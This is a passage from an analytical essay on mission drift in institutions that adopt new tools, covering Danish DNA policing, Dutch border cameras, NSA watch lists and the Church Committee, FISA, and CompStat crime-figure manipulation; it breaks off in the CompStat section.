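# Mission drift in courts, police, intelligence agencies and militaries that adopt AI

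## What an institution's mission is and how a new tool can change it

Mission drift is a change in the purpose an institution actually pursues, without an open decision by anyone with the authority to change it. Writers on government and surveillance have described it, under various names, in courts, police forces, intelligence agencies and militaries. Legislatures give these bodies unusual powers (to detain people, search them, listen to their calls, kill them) for particular ends, so a quiet change of ends matters more there than in a parks department. The adoption of new analytical tools is one common occasion for drift. Since 1945 these institutions have adopted computers that sort intercepted messages, weekly crime statistics, scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court and, most recently, general-purpose AI systems built on large language models, which users can direct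 to almost any task with plain-language instructions.

A Danish police database shows the process on a small scale. In 2000 Denmark set up a national register of DNA profiles for investigating a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate about the register. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces how police came to use it for burglary anyway. In autumn 2000 the police on the island of Bornholm had a burglary problem. A new laboratory technique could draw a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, where the old one had needed visible blood or semen, and burglars often left cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind. The law barred police from registering known burglars but let them register unidentified traces from any crime scene. So the Bornholm police collected the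 litter, asked the national police to store the profiles, and compared each burglary suspect's blood sample with them. One early match led to a burglar who eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most other districts adopted the method, and by 2004 the register held more unidentified burglary profiles than all other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament changed the law so that police could register burglars too.

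The mission of an institution is the purpose it exists to serve, as stated in law or orders and as its staff understand it. An authorised change is a change of purpose that a legislature, court or other entitled body makes openly. By these definitions the Danish parliament made an authorised change in 2005, and what happened before that was drift. The distinction is a little less clear than this suggests, because Danish police had always had the job of solving burglaries, so their overall mission hardly changed. The purpose of the register did change, and with it the limit on whose genetic traces police could use and for what. By 2005 members of parliament were deciding what to do about a method that most districts already used, rather than whether police should start hunting burglars with DNA.

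### Law, daily tasks and measures

An institution's mission shows in its founding law, in what its staff do each day, and in how superiors measure their performance, though these can conflict.

The law usually leaves officials a good deal to interpret. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public bodies have two purposes: to carry out faithfully what the legislature enacts, and to act as stewards, keeping conditions stable over the long term for the public and for the government itself. These purposes can conflict, and nobody can write instructions for every case a front-line official will meet.

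Institutions form their sense of purpose mostly through their daily work. The political scientist James Q. Wilson studied American agencies from the military to the Postal Service and concluded that each builds its own culture around its critical tasks (Wilson, 1989). *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) summarizes his view that front-line staff, whom he called "operators", define an agency's culture by what they do, how they do it and what they pass on as the accepted way. If that is right, a tool that changes their daily tasks can change the agency's working purpose even if its statute stays the same.

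Something like this happened on the Dutch border, where the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, a military police force, makes spot checks on motorways within twenty kilometres of Belgium and Germany. Officers need no reasonable suspicion to stop a car, as long as they are looking for irregular migration, human smuggling or identity fraud. If they come across drugs while doing so, they may act. In 2012 the force introduced Amigo-boras, a camera system that reads number plates and picks out vehicles by risk profile. In January 2016 it gained formal permission to use the system against crime, matching plates to police data on crimes such as drug and weapons trafficking. Officials maintained that nothing had changed, since officers had the same powers as before. Dekkers (2019) doubts this in *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*. Officers had been allowed to deal with crimes they came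 across, but now they were using the cameras to look for them. Dekkers concludes that the goals of the checks changed, "albeit unofficially". In this case, giving the tool a new function changed the mission of the officers using it.

Staff also grow attached to certain tasks. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick argued that defining the mission is a leader's central duty. In his terms, an organisation becomes an institution when people "infuse" it "with value" beyond what its work technically needs. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, the test is expendability, meaning whether members will discard a structure once it becomes less efficient. A tool that begins as an aid can become something staff will not give up.

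Which tools get that treatment probably depends on what Halperin and Clapp, in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, call "organizational essence", the dominant view within an organisation of what its missions and capabilities should be. Most of the Dutch officers, for example, thought it was their duty to fight crime in the broad sense. They had little use for Amigo-boras while it only flagged cars by country of origin, which they could see for themselves, and complained that an expensive system was going to waste. They wanted the version that matched their own idea of the job.

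Measures can pull staff away from both the law and their own idea of the job. Campbell's law, which the American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Officers then fail to record complaints, or delay recording them until they have a solution, as the article *Campbell's Law* recounts, and they press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, which Washington State University's *Campbell's Law and Performance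 Evaluations* (2015) sets beside Campbell's, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law bears on mission because it adds that the work behind the number changes too.

### Three forms of drift

Scope drift happens when an institution applies a capability to new people, subjects or aims. Suppose a coastguard buys satellite software to find boats in distress. Two years later its analysts spend most of their time using it to find unlicensed fishing boats, though no minister or legislature has asked them to.

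Lawyers and surveillance scholars usually call this function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Both of the quoted words matter: the change is one of kind, and it happens in steps too small for anyone to notice that they have crossed a line. Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this treats repurposing as an exception, when designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. Kornweitz also thinks the word "creep" hides the question of who got to fix the "proper" purpose in the first place. This is a strong objection if the baseline is the purpose of the tool, and stronger still for general-purpose AI, which has no particular purpose to creep away from. It has less force if the baseline is the mission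 of the institution, because a court or an army has a purpose in law whatever software it buys. (Some of those purposes are so broad, national security above all, that nearly any use will fit them. That is also why purpose limitation, the legal rule that ties data to the purpose stated at collection, tends to give way there.)

In weight drift, an institution keeps the same aims but gives one of them more weight in its decisions. Suppose a parole board has to balance public safety against a prisoner's chance of rebuilding a life, and starts to receive a forecast of reoffending for each case. Members still discuss both aims, but they now decide most cases on public safety because it has a number attached.

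Schmitz and Bryson's two purposes give a general reason to expect this. A public body that falls well short of what it could achieve may use AI to get better at one purpose without getting worse at the other. A body already near the limit can improve at one only by getting worse at the other, so a system that speeds up the execution of policy may reduce the slowness and variety of judgement that support stability. Schmitz and Bryson consider this outcome plausible but avoidable.

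Goal displacement happens when a measure or procedure meant to serve a goal becomes the goal. Suppose an intelligence agency counts reports to check whether its analysts keep ministers informed. Analysts learn to split one finding into five short reports, and ministers end up knowing less.

The classic account is by the sociologist Robert Merton, who was writing about rules rather than computers. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he argues that a bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it trains officials in strict devotion to the rules. Officials then come to treat the rules as absolutes, regardless of their purposes, and adapt badly to cases the rule-makers did not foresee. The discipline that makes the organisation efficient in general therefore makes it fail in particular cases. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole.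 American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, although he had spent the time on an American ship as a member of an American expedition. Merton adds that people inside the group seldom fully see the problem, since the rules have come to mean something to them. If he is right, an institution's own staff are poorly placed to notice this kind of drift, and an outside body may have to look for it.

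The three forms can overlap, and an institution can undergo any of them in the open. Swedish surveillance law is hard to classify. In the 1970s parliament allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom Sweden wanted to deport as members of terrorist organisations but could not send home, usually no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s, after the murder of the prime minister Olof Palme, official committees refused to go further. An act of 2007 did go further, and the government defended it by citing the older law as precedent. Markus Naarttijärvi, who tells this history in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), found that lawmakers had also kept reusing, almost word for word, an old judgement that records of who called whom are much less sensitive than the calls themselves. That judgement dated from the time of landlines, but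 by the time of a 2012 act the same category of data included where a person's phone had been. Each of these changes was authorised, so none counts as drift in the strict sense. But a parliament that votes on an outdated description of a technology has not really decided how to weigh privacy against security, and defining drift only by whether a change was authorised leaves this out.

### Facts and weights in a single decision

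A decision combines a judgement of the facts with a set of weights on competing aims, and a tool can change either. Take a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. Let *p* be the chance that the defendant commits an offence if released, *S* the weight the judge gives to preventing an offence, and *L* the weight on not jailing someone whom no court has convicted. The judge detains when

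*p* × *S* > *L*

which is the same as saying when *p* is above *L*/*S*. With *S* = 10 and *L* = 2, the threshold is 20%. A defendant whom the judge puts at 15% comes out at 1.5 against 2, and goes home.

Suppose a court buys a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to do something. The score for one defendant is 25%, and the judge believes it. The judge then calculates that the expected harm of release is 2.5 and the harm of detention is 2, so the judge detains the defendant. The judge's aims haven't changed, and if the score is accurate, the court is doing its old job better.

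Suppose instead that the score comes back at 15%, exactly what the judge had guessed. The judge has learned nothing new about the defendant, but the figure is now at the top of the file, where others will see it if the release goes wrong. If that moves *S* from 10 to 15, the calculation becomes 2.25 against 2, and the same defendant goes to jail. Now suppose that of 100 defendants, 40 are at 5%, 30 at 15% and 30 at 25%. With *S* at 10, the judge detains 30 people. With *S* at 15, the threshold falls to about 13% and the judge detains 60, under the same statute and with the same estimates. This can happen even if the scores are accurate, because they put a figure on one aim and not on the other.

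Both changes look the same from outside, because in each case more people go to jail after a court adopts the tool. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare decisions made with and without the risk score about defendants of equal estimated risk, as Ben Green and Yiling Chen did in an experiment.

A score can also cause goal displacement through the data used to build it. Most such tools are trained on arrests, because nobody has a full record of offences, so a judge who follows the score is working to prevent arrests rather than offences. If two defendants each have a 20% chance of offending, but police make an arrest for half of all offences in one defendant's neighbourhood and a tenth in the other's, their chances of arrest are 10% and 2%. An accurate arrest score would then rate one defendant as five times as risky as the other, although they are equally dangerous.

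### Capability, politics or proper adaptation

When an institution's purpose shifts after it adopts a new tool, the tool may have driven the change, because staff found something they could now do and did it. The tool may also have had little to do with the change, and only served a purpose that ministers or voters already had. Or the shift may be a proper adaptation, in which the institution pursues its old mission by means that nobody foresaw when the law was written.

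A new capability was not enough on its own to change police practice on Bornholm, even though the laboratory technique came first and parliament last. Bøge and Lauritsen reject the idea that a technology spreads by its own momentum until something stops it. The technique was available to the whole country, but the practice began where a local force had a problem and spotted a loophole. Bøge and Lauritsen also describe how a plan to link all EU police DNA databases by August 2011 was still only partly working five years after that date, held back by missing databases, incompatible software and governments that could not find majorities.

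In Sweden, by contrast, the timing of the move to wider powers fits political demand much better than it fits any new tool. Terrorism was already frequent and phone tapping was an old technique when the committees of the late 1980s refused such powers. Sweden accepted them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London. Still, agencies do not respond to demand mechanically. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) quotes Wilson's remark that they are "not billiard balls". He also wrote that officials with room to choose respond to all the incentives on them.

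The Dutch cameras show how hard it can be to separate capability from demand. In 2012 the responsible minister told parliament that the system would have no automated connection to databases, but the same year said the government was looking into using it for crime control. Demand came from politicians, who soon named drug traffickers and fuel thieves as targets, and from officers on the road, who wanted the same. Yet the force had tried out criminal blacklists in a pilot that began in 2007, and two of the people Dekkers interviewed said that wider use had always been the idea and that a narrow version was easier to get through parliament. On their account, the people who built the system knew what it could do and waited. Dekkers judges that policy-makers took the decisive steps, with strong support from below. He also draws five conditions for function creep from earlier studies: no clear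 policy on use, an unmet demand, small steps that each set a precedent, a technology that can do more than it currently does, and a shift in politics. Capability and demand are both on that list, so it is probably useful to ask of any one case which of them was missing until just before the change.

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a tool caused a change in an institution's mission. Timing is the easiest to establish. If officials were asking for the new use years before the tool existed, the tool at most helped the change happen. It also matters who asked for the new use, and internal requests and pilot projects are better evidence of this than ministers' later explanations. The most informative evidence comes from comparing similar institutions under similar political pressure, some with the tool and some without. If both groups shift by the same amount, the tool did not cause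 the shift. Such comparisons are rare because police forces and spy agencies do not adopt tools at random, and the first buyers are often those that already wanted to change. The Danish, Dutch and Swedish studies each follow a single country, and they are much better at showing how a change happened than what would have happened without the tool.

Proper adaptation needs a different test because it depends on whether the change was legitimate, not on what caused it. An earlier abstract by Koops asks why people call the expansion of a system "function creep" rather than "innovation", and often the answer is that they dislike the new use. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess a system regularly and, where its function has changed, to make those responsible argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do. An observer can then check whether anyone made that argument,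 to a body that could have refused, before the new use became routine. The Bornholm police kept to the letter of the law, and the press could read about their success in early 2001, so they were hardly acting in secret. But the legislature did not respond until 2005, when the register already held more burglary traces than anything else.

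## Signals intelligence from 1945 to 1978 and the Church Committee

President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, with a top-secret memorandum in October 1952. No statute defined its work, and for more than twenty years it operated under executive directives. In that time it read telegrams that American companies secretly handed over, searched intercepted messages for the names of antiwar and civil rights activists, and listened to telephone calls for a drugs agency. Most of the public record of this comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, and especially from its staff report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976).

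### An agency without a charter

The NSA replaced the Armed Forces Security Agency, through which the military had tried to bring its code-breakers together after the Second World War. It protected the government's communications and produced intelligence from foreign ones. Lew Allen (1975), in *Statement of Lt General Lew Allen, Jr., Director National Security Agency*, illustrated the value of this work by telling senators that Admiral Nimitz reportedly thought reading enemy radio messages was worth another fleet in the Pacific. Allen had become director in August 1973, so most of what he had to explain had happened before he arrived.

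Congress passed laws protecting the secrecy of signals intelligence in 1950, 1959 and 1964 and approved the NSA's budget every year, and Allen cited this record as evidence of the agency's authority. But none of those laws limited what the NSA could collect, or about whom. The CIA's 1947 founding statute, by contrast, barred it from exercising law-enforcement powers. The NSA's general counsel told the committee that no statute controlled, limited or defined the agency's signals intelligence. He also maintained that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted their international communications for foreign intelligence.

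Truman's memorandum and the main directive under it confined the NSA to "foreign communications" without defining the term. In practice the agency required that at least one end of the link be abroad, so it could collect any call or telegram between an American at home and someone overseas. A separate directive excluded messages between private Americans, but the agency treated it as a security rule rather than a definition of its mission, and did not always apply it. "Foreign intelligence" was an even looser term, and the committee found that its meaning broadened or narrowed depending on what policymakers wanted to know.

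It is hard to say whether the NSA drifted from its purpose, because its superiors kept redefining that purpose. But its staff had a firmer idea of the job. One senior official testified that they did not understand it to include supporting a law-enforcement agency. Benson Buffham, the deputy director, believed that the mission in the directives did not cover intercepting messages between Americans. The staff's understanding is probably the better baseline, and by that baseline the agency drifted.

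### Copying the telegrams

The telegram programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, was older than the NSA. During the war, censors had access to all international messages and passed relevant foreign ones to military intelligence. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep seeing foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two men to New York to ask for access from the three companies that carried most of them. ITT refused. Western Union agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the practice illegal. The Army's men then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to hold out. ITT's president gave in on condition that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Copying began within weeks, and the committee found no document showing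 that the Attorney General had given the assurance.

The government briefly tried to make the arrangement lawful. In December 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, promised ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office asked Congress to relax section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which barred telegraph staff from disclosing messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in closed session, though not unanimously. Forrestal's representative then told its chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. The copying continued for almost 27 more years, and officials never again made the case for SHAMROCK to a body that could refuse it.

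At first, people sorted the messages by hand. RCA handed over paper tapes of all its international messages in New York, and Army staff on its premises picked out the foreign traffic. Western Union's employees photographed selected telegrams on microfilm, which a courier collected at about four each morning. The tapes and film then went to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, several times a week. The volume was so large that witnesses doubted anyone could have selected messages by their content.

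RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 the NSA could sort those tapes by computer, checking each telegram against the agency's list of things to look for. ITT switched to tape around 1965. Couriers carried the reels to Fort Meade and back on the same day until 1966, when the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy them. In the last two or three years of the programme, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

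The programme changed character without anyone having to decide that it should. A clerk looking for embassy telegrams by hand would pass over the private ones, but a computer could check every telegram for a name with almost no extra effort, and from 1964 the names could be those of Americans. It is hard to tell how much difference this made. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, the committee lawyer L. Britt Snider recalls an NSA official insisting that analysts were in practice too busy with "the real stuff" to look at Americans' telegrams. But Louis Tordella, the agency's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, conceded to Snider that the NSA had searched the telegrams for some Americans by name. The committee did not establish how many reports came from telegrams and how many from other intercepts.

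Very few people were in a position to notice. One lower-level manager ran SHAMROCK from 1952 to 1970, and Tordella told Snider that he sometimes went years without hearing about it. The companies' witnesses said they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence, and none could recall asking. In 1968 an executive at Western Union International found the microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company asked the NSA's courier what the arrangement was based on, but the courier did not know.

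### Watch lists and MINARET

A watch list was a list of words, places and names that analysts used to pick messages out of intercepted communications. Most of the names were always foreign. In the early 1960s the FBI began sending the NSA the names of Americans and American firms with dealings in Cuba, and the Secret Service sent names connected to threats to the President. These requests were occasional, and the NSA had no office to handle them until 1962.

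On 20 October 1967, the Army's intelligence chief, General William Yarborough, cabled the NSA to ask whether foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" and "Black Power" groups, and who in those groups was in touch with foreign agents. The Army had set up a civil disturbance unit under pressure from the White House, the FBI and the Attorney General. A senior NSA official remembered the request as unprecedented. The next day the NSA's director told the other intelligence agencies that he was putting more effort into the Army's request, and names began to arrive. In *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the Church Committee counted about 1,200 American names on the NSA's watch list between 1967 and 1973, and another 450 on a separate list for drugs.

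| Who supplied the names | American names | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | about 950 | Foreign ties of protest groups and "extremists" |
| Secret Service | about 180 | Dangers to the President and other officials |
| NSA | 50 to 75 | Additions to other agencies' entries, such as a listed group's officers |
| CIA | about 30 | Foreign links of alleged radicals |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | Travel to North Vietnam |
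| Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs | 450 (separate list) | Drug trafficking |

The lists led the NSA to intercept messages of people who were not on them. If an organisation was listed, the agency might intercept all its members' messages, and if a person was listed, any message that mentioned that person. Analysts received a message that mentioned a senator's wife, discussions of a peace concert, a correspondent's dispatch to a New York magazine, and a pro-war activist's invitations to speakers.

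In July 1969 an assistant director of the NSA issued a charter for the work under the codename MINARET. Agencies could no longer add names by telephone or word of mouth, and staff reviewed the lists more systematically. But the charter also widened the purpose. Yarborough had asked about foreign influence on American groups. MINARET covered that and also information on Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", even if there was no foreign element.

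The results were poor. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports, roughly a tenth of them drawn from messages between two Americans, and the committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control. An FBI official testified that supplying names had brought in very little of use. Allen credited the lists with preventing a major terrorist act, but thought the secrecy around the reports had much reduced their value.

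### The drug list

The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, a police agency, approached the NSA in April 1970. It believed that dealers were arranging shipments from public telephones in New York, including one at Grand Central Station, but had concluded that it could not legally tap the booths. The NSA could instead intercept the international links that carried the calls. It began doing so in September 1970 and eventually covered 19 links to South America. These links carried many more calls than a tap on the booths would have caught, because the telephone network routed international calls from cities all over the United States through New York.

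This was a bigger step than the political watch lists, for which the NSA had searched only traffic it was already collecting, because now it was collecting traffic specifically for the customer. The bureau supplied its 450 American names, and about 1,900 reports went to the bureau and the CIA. (Allen reversed the figures, giving about 2,000 reports on drugs and 1,900 on everything else.) At the main listening station, on the East Coast, operators sent fewer than a tenth of the intercepted calls to headquarters, which passed on fewer than a tenth of those, so fewer than 1 in 100 intercepted calls led to a report.

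The NSA justified the work as foreign intelligence because drugs crossed borders. Its handling of the names suggests some discomfort. The East Coast operators were young servicemen on short tours, and the agency did not want to trust them with a list of Americans, so in October 1972 it asked the CIA to lend it career operators.

### Who was driving it

Senator John Tower, the committee's vice chairman, argued in the hearings that the NSA had responded mechanically to orders and that the senators should instead ask who gave them (Church Committee, *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights*, 1976). Much of the evidence, including the timing, supports him. Other agencies supplied nearly all the names. The FBI was offering names in 1962, before the NSA could sort telegrams by computer, and the lists stayed small for three years after it could. They grew when the White House became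 alarmed about unrest.

The NSA had more say than Tower acknowledged. Its staff wrote the MINARET charter and told the other agencies about the new procedures only once they were in place. The same FBI official who thought little of the results testified that most of the material he saw came because the NSA knew what interested the Bureau, not because the Bureau had asked for it. Allen told the senators that the NSA had also turned away at least two large batches of names because the requests looked like police work.

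The demand arose partly because the capability existed. The narcotics bureau turned to the NSA because the NSA could intercept calls that the bureau believed it could not lawfully tap. Without the intercept stations, the bureau would still have wanted the calls, but it would have had to persuade a judge or go without. I think politics explains why the lists grew when they did, while the technology explains why they could grow so easily and take in so many bystanders.

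The drug intercepts also allow a rough comparison of the CIA and the NSA, which for a few months monitored the same circuits for the same customer. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, reviewed the work three months after it began. He concluded in January 1973 that it might violate section 605 and that it served law enforcement, which was outside the CIA's charter. The CIA stopped, while the NSA, which had no charter, continued until June. Both agencies had the capability and faced the same demand, so the CIA's charter seems to have made the difference. But one comparison over a few months is thin evidence, and the charter had not kept the CIA from compiling files on antiwar activists.

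### What insiders could have seen

The definition of the agency's mission as "foreign intelligence" no longer excluded anything, because every request came with some foreign connection, such as a trip to Hanoi, a supplier in South America or the possibility that Moscow was paying for a march. The agency's lawyers would have struggled to name a politically urgent subject that fell outside that definition.

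The NSA also hid its role. The MINARET charter instructed staff to restrict knowledge that the NSA was collecting the information. The agency delivered reports by hand, without serial numbers or its name, for "background use only", and asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. It did not handle even its most sensitive legitimate intelligence that way. NSA officials explained that they were protecting their sources and the privacy of the Americans concerned, and Allen thought his predecessors had wanted to keep the material out of police hands. Those motives may well have been real, but all of them imply that staff knew this was not ordinary work.

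The United States Intelligence Board, on which the main intelligence agencies sat, normally set the NSA's requirements. It never approved a requirement on civil disturbances and never discussed targeting Americans. It did approve one on drug trafficking in August 1971, more than a year after the intercepts had begun. NSA officials argued that board members had in effect approved the lists by sending in names. The Church Committee noted that formal approval would also have let more people know about the programme, which the agency did not want. In January 1971 Noel Gayler, then the NSA's director, sent a memorandum on the agency's help with domestic intelligence to the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General, and neither stopped it. Their knowledge gave the programme some cover, but was far from an open decision to approve it.

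In 1970 Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide, made the one proposal to formally authorize the work. His plan would have used the intelligence agencies against domestic unrest and increased the interception of Americans' messages. The NSA thought that an expansion needed the President's approval, and one option in the plan was to rewrite the directives to permit it. According to Buffham, the White House approved the plan and then withdrew it. The NSA continued to use its existing lists. When a senator asked Buffham if the agency had considered whether the expansion would be legal, he replied that the question "didn't enter into the discussions".

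Congress knew less about the NSA than its routine contact with the agency suggested. Allen could point to seven hours of testimony on a single budget, more than a hundred follow-up questions and resident auditors at Fort Meade since 1955. Yet he had no evidence that any earlier director had told Congress about the watch lists. When Snider visited the two Senate committees that funded the agency, each had one staff member cleared for NSA information. The two had figures on budgets and programmes but nothing on conduct, and neither knew of anything that might raise concern. One explained that the agency focused on foreign targets. The auditors and committees checked how the NSA spent its money, and the accounts would not have shown whose names were on a watch list.

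### How the programmes ended

Houston's opinion prompted the first review inside the NSA. The agency ended the drug intercepts in June 1973 and then destroyed the records, although it ordinarily kept material for five years or more. It kept monitoring some of the same links for other intelligence until July 1975. In August 1973 the CIA, again on its lawyers' advice, gave up the Manhattan office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA rented another office and continued SHAMROCK for nearly two more years.

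A criminal case in 1973 ended the political watch lists. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Keith* that the President could not order warrantless wiretaps of purely domestic groups. The 1973 defendants belonged to an organisation that the Secret Service and FBI had put on an NSA list. Officials had to disclose that a "foreign intelligence intercept" had picked up some of a defendant's communications, and the government dropped the case to avoid revealing more. Henry Petersen, the assistant attorney general handling the case, had never heard of the watch lists.

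Allen became director that August. He suspended the reports and wrote to the agencies that had supplied names, asking them to confirm that their requests were proper. On 1 October Attorney General Elliot Richardson told him that the lists were of questionable legality in light of *Keith*, and that autumn the NSA stopped accepting Americans' names. The agency still maintained that it had collected the messages incidentally. Allen deserves credit for his part, but the committee attributed the decision largely to *Keith* and to the fear that trials would expose the NSA's methods.

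The Senate investigation began more than a year later. Snider and a colleague made no progress for months, and their interviews with NSA retirees didn't help. In May 1975 the committee obtained an 800-page file of CIA employees' recollections of past abuses. It mentioned the NSA twice in passing, once about the office in New York and once about monitoring antiwar activists. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May. The NSA's stated reasons were that the programme no longer produced much and that the risk of exposure had grown.

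President Ford let Allen testify about the watch lists but refused to let anyone testify about SHAMROCK, according to the White House decision memorandum *NSA Open Hearings* (27 October 1975). The memorandum's main argument for silence was the need to protect the companies that had cooperated. Attorney General Edward Levi then appealed to the committee in person on Ford's behalf. Tower warned that publication would make foreign intelligence services less willing to work with the United States. Church replied that the programme was over, involved no secret technology and appeared to be unlawful, and that classification should not hide wrongdoing. The committee voted seven to three to publish, and on 6 November 1975 Church read out the account, including the companies' names. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had overridden a president in this way.

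Snider had privately recommended leaving out the companies' names, and the companies did face lawsuits and a hostile House hearing. He later concluded that cooperation had survived, with written agreements and more lawyers, and that the NSA had become scrupulous about Americans' communications. He was the CIA's inspector general by then, which gave him a close view of the agencies and perhaps some sympathy for them.

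### What the 1978 Act settled

The committee worried most that the NSA had ended the watch lists by its own choice. No statute forbade them and no court had ruled on them, so a president could have ordered the agency to start again. Levi, who had argued against publication, backed a bill on surveillance warrants the following spring. A later version became the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which President Carter signed in October 1978.

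The Act created a special court of seven federal judges, chosen by the Chief Justice, to hear the government's applications in secret. To obtain an order, officials had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and a senior official had to certify that the purpose was to obtain foreign intelligence. The judges could not treat an American as a foreign agent solely for activities protected by the First Amendment, such as speech and protest. The Act also made unauthorised surveillance a crime and repealed the 1968 clause on presidential power that Allen had quoted to the senators.

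Most of what the NSA had done would have needed a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act covered intercepting, inside the United States, any wire message to or from someone in the country, which included most of SHAMROCK. It also covered deliberately targeting a particular American in the country, by wire or radio, which included the watch lists. Few of the protesters on those lists would have met the test for a foreign agent, which the court order required. The narcotics bureau would ordinarily have had to seek a criminal wiretap warrant for its suspects.

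The gaps were in the places where the NSA did most of its work. The Act did not reach interception abroad, or the collection of international radio traffic as long as nobody was targeting a particular American in the United States. The committee had noted that a growing share of calls and telegrams travelled through the air. For Americans overseas, the only safeguards were in executive orders. (Both the line between wire and radio and the Act's secret court became central to the disputes over bulk collection and Section 702 after 2001.)

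The Act also left much of the problem of incidental collection unsolved. An agency that monitors a whole link will pick up messages from Americans it never targeted. Levi had told the committee that the NSA could pass on foreign intelligence from these messages without a warrant, while Philip Heymann of Harvard Law School had told it that the agency should need one. The Act required rules to limit the use of such material, but only for surveillance that it covered. Congress also did not enact the charter that the committee had called for. Senators introduced a bill in 1978 to define the duties of all the intelligence agencies, but it never became law, and the NSA's mission continued to rest on executive orders.

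## CompStat and police command by crime statistics since 1994

In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) began using up-to-date crime figures to hold its local commanders accountable, under a system called CompStat (short for "compare statistics"). The NYPD publicized CompStat, and police forces across the United States and abroad copied it. Its defenders credit it with the longest and steepest fall in crime on record. Its best-known critics accept that crime fell a great deal, but argue that commanders came to focus on improving the figures rather than making the streets safer, which would be goal displacement.

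### Figures, maps and meetings

Before CompStat, senior officers received crime data about six months late and did nothing with them, according to a defence of the system in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market think tank the Manhattan Institute. CompStat gave them current figures and plotted crimes on computer maps. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) lists four principles of CompStat: accurate and timely information, rapid deployment of officers, effective tactics, and follow-up that holds commanders to account.

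Every week or two, headquarters staff follow up in meetings where they question precinct commanders about crime in their areas, in front of their peers. If the map shows a cluster of burglaries around one subway station, the commander has to explain what officers are doing about it, and later whether it worked. Commanders without good answers have risked public embarrassment and sometimes their jobs. *The Crime Numbers Game* (Allinson, 2012), a review of a critical book of the same title, describes how the department also set numerical targets for cutting crime.

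CompStat meetings concentrate on seven serious offences: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (theft above a set value) and car theft. Misdemeanours, which are less serious, matter much less to a commander's record. The public could not see the NYPD's misdemeanour figures until *The New York Times* sued for them in 2010.

CompStat spread quickly. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) cites a 2011 survey by an association of police executives in which 79% of the 166 forces that replied were using it.

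### Crime reduction as the first aim

CompStat's founders meant to change what the police were for. A police chief who had served in the NYPD told City Journal that officers used to drive around their sectors waiting for victims to call. Under CompStat, a precinct commander had to bring crime down, and answering calls well was no longer enough. The change was authorised, since the mayor appoints the police commissioner and William Bratton, the commissioner in 1994, reordered the department's priorities in public.

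The same chief described how a commander who had been shouted at in a meeting would go back and shout at officers to act against people smoking marijuana or drinking on the corner. Critics of Raymond Kelly, commissioner from 2002 to 2013, alleged that the department also pressed officers to stop more pedestrians whom they considered suspicious. Bratton distanced himself from that policy when he returned as commissioner in 2014. City Journal (2014) reported that felonies fell by another 4% that year. The City of New York recorded 109,299 major felonies in the fiscal year 2012 and 105,614 in 2016. Crime did not surge when the leadership changed its approach to stops, though total crime is a crude measure of any single tactic's effect.

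### How a felony drops out of the count

In New York, stealing goods worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, a felony, while stealing goods worth less is petty larceny, a misdemeanour that is not among the seven offences. Suppose a thief takes a bag from a café. The victim values the laptop inside at $800, the phone at $250 and the bag at $100, a total of $1,150, and the officer records a grand larceny. At the station, a supervisor looks up second-hand prices on eBay, finds $600, $200 and $80, and changes the total to $880. The theft is now recorded as a petty larceny and no longer counted among the seven offences, although the victim has lost the same things.

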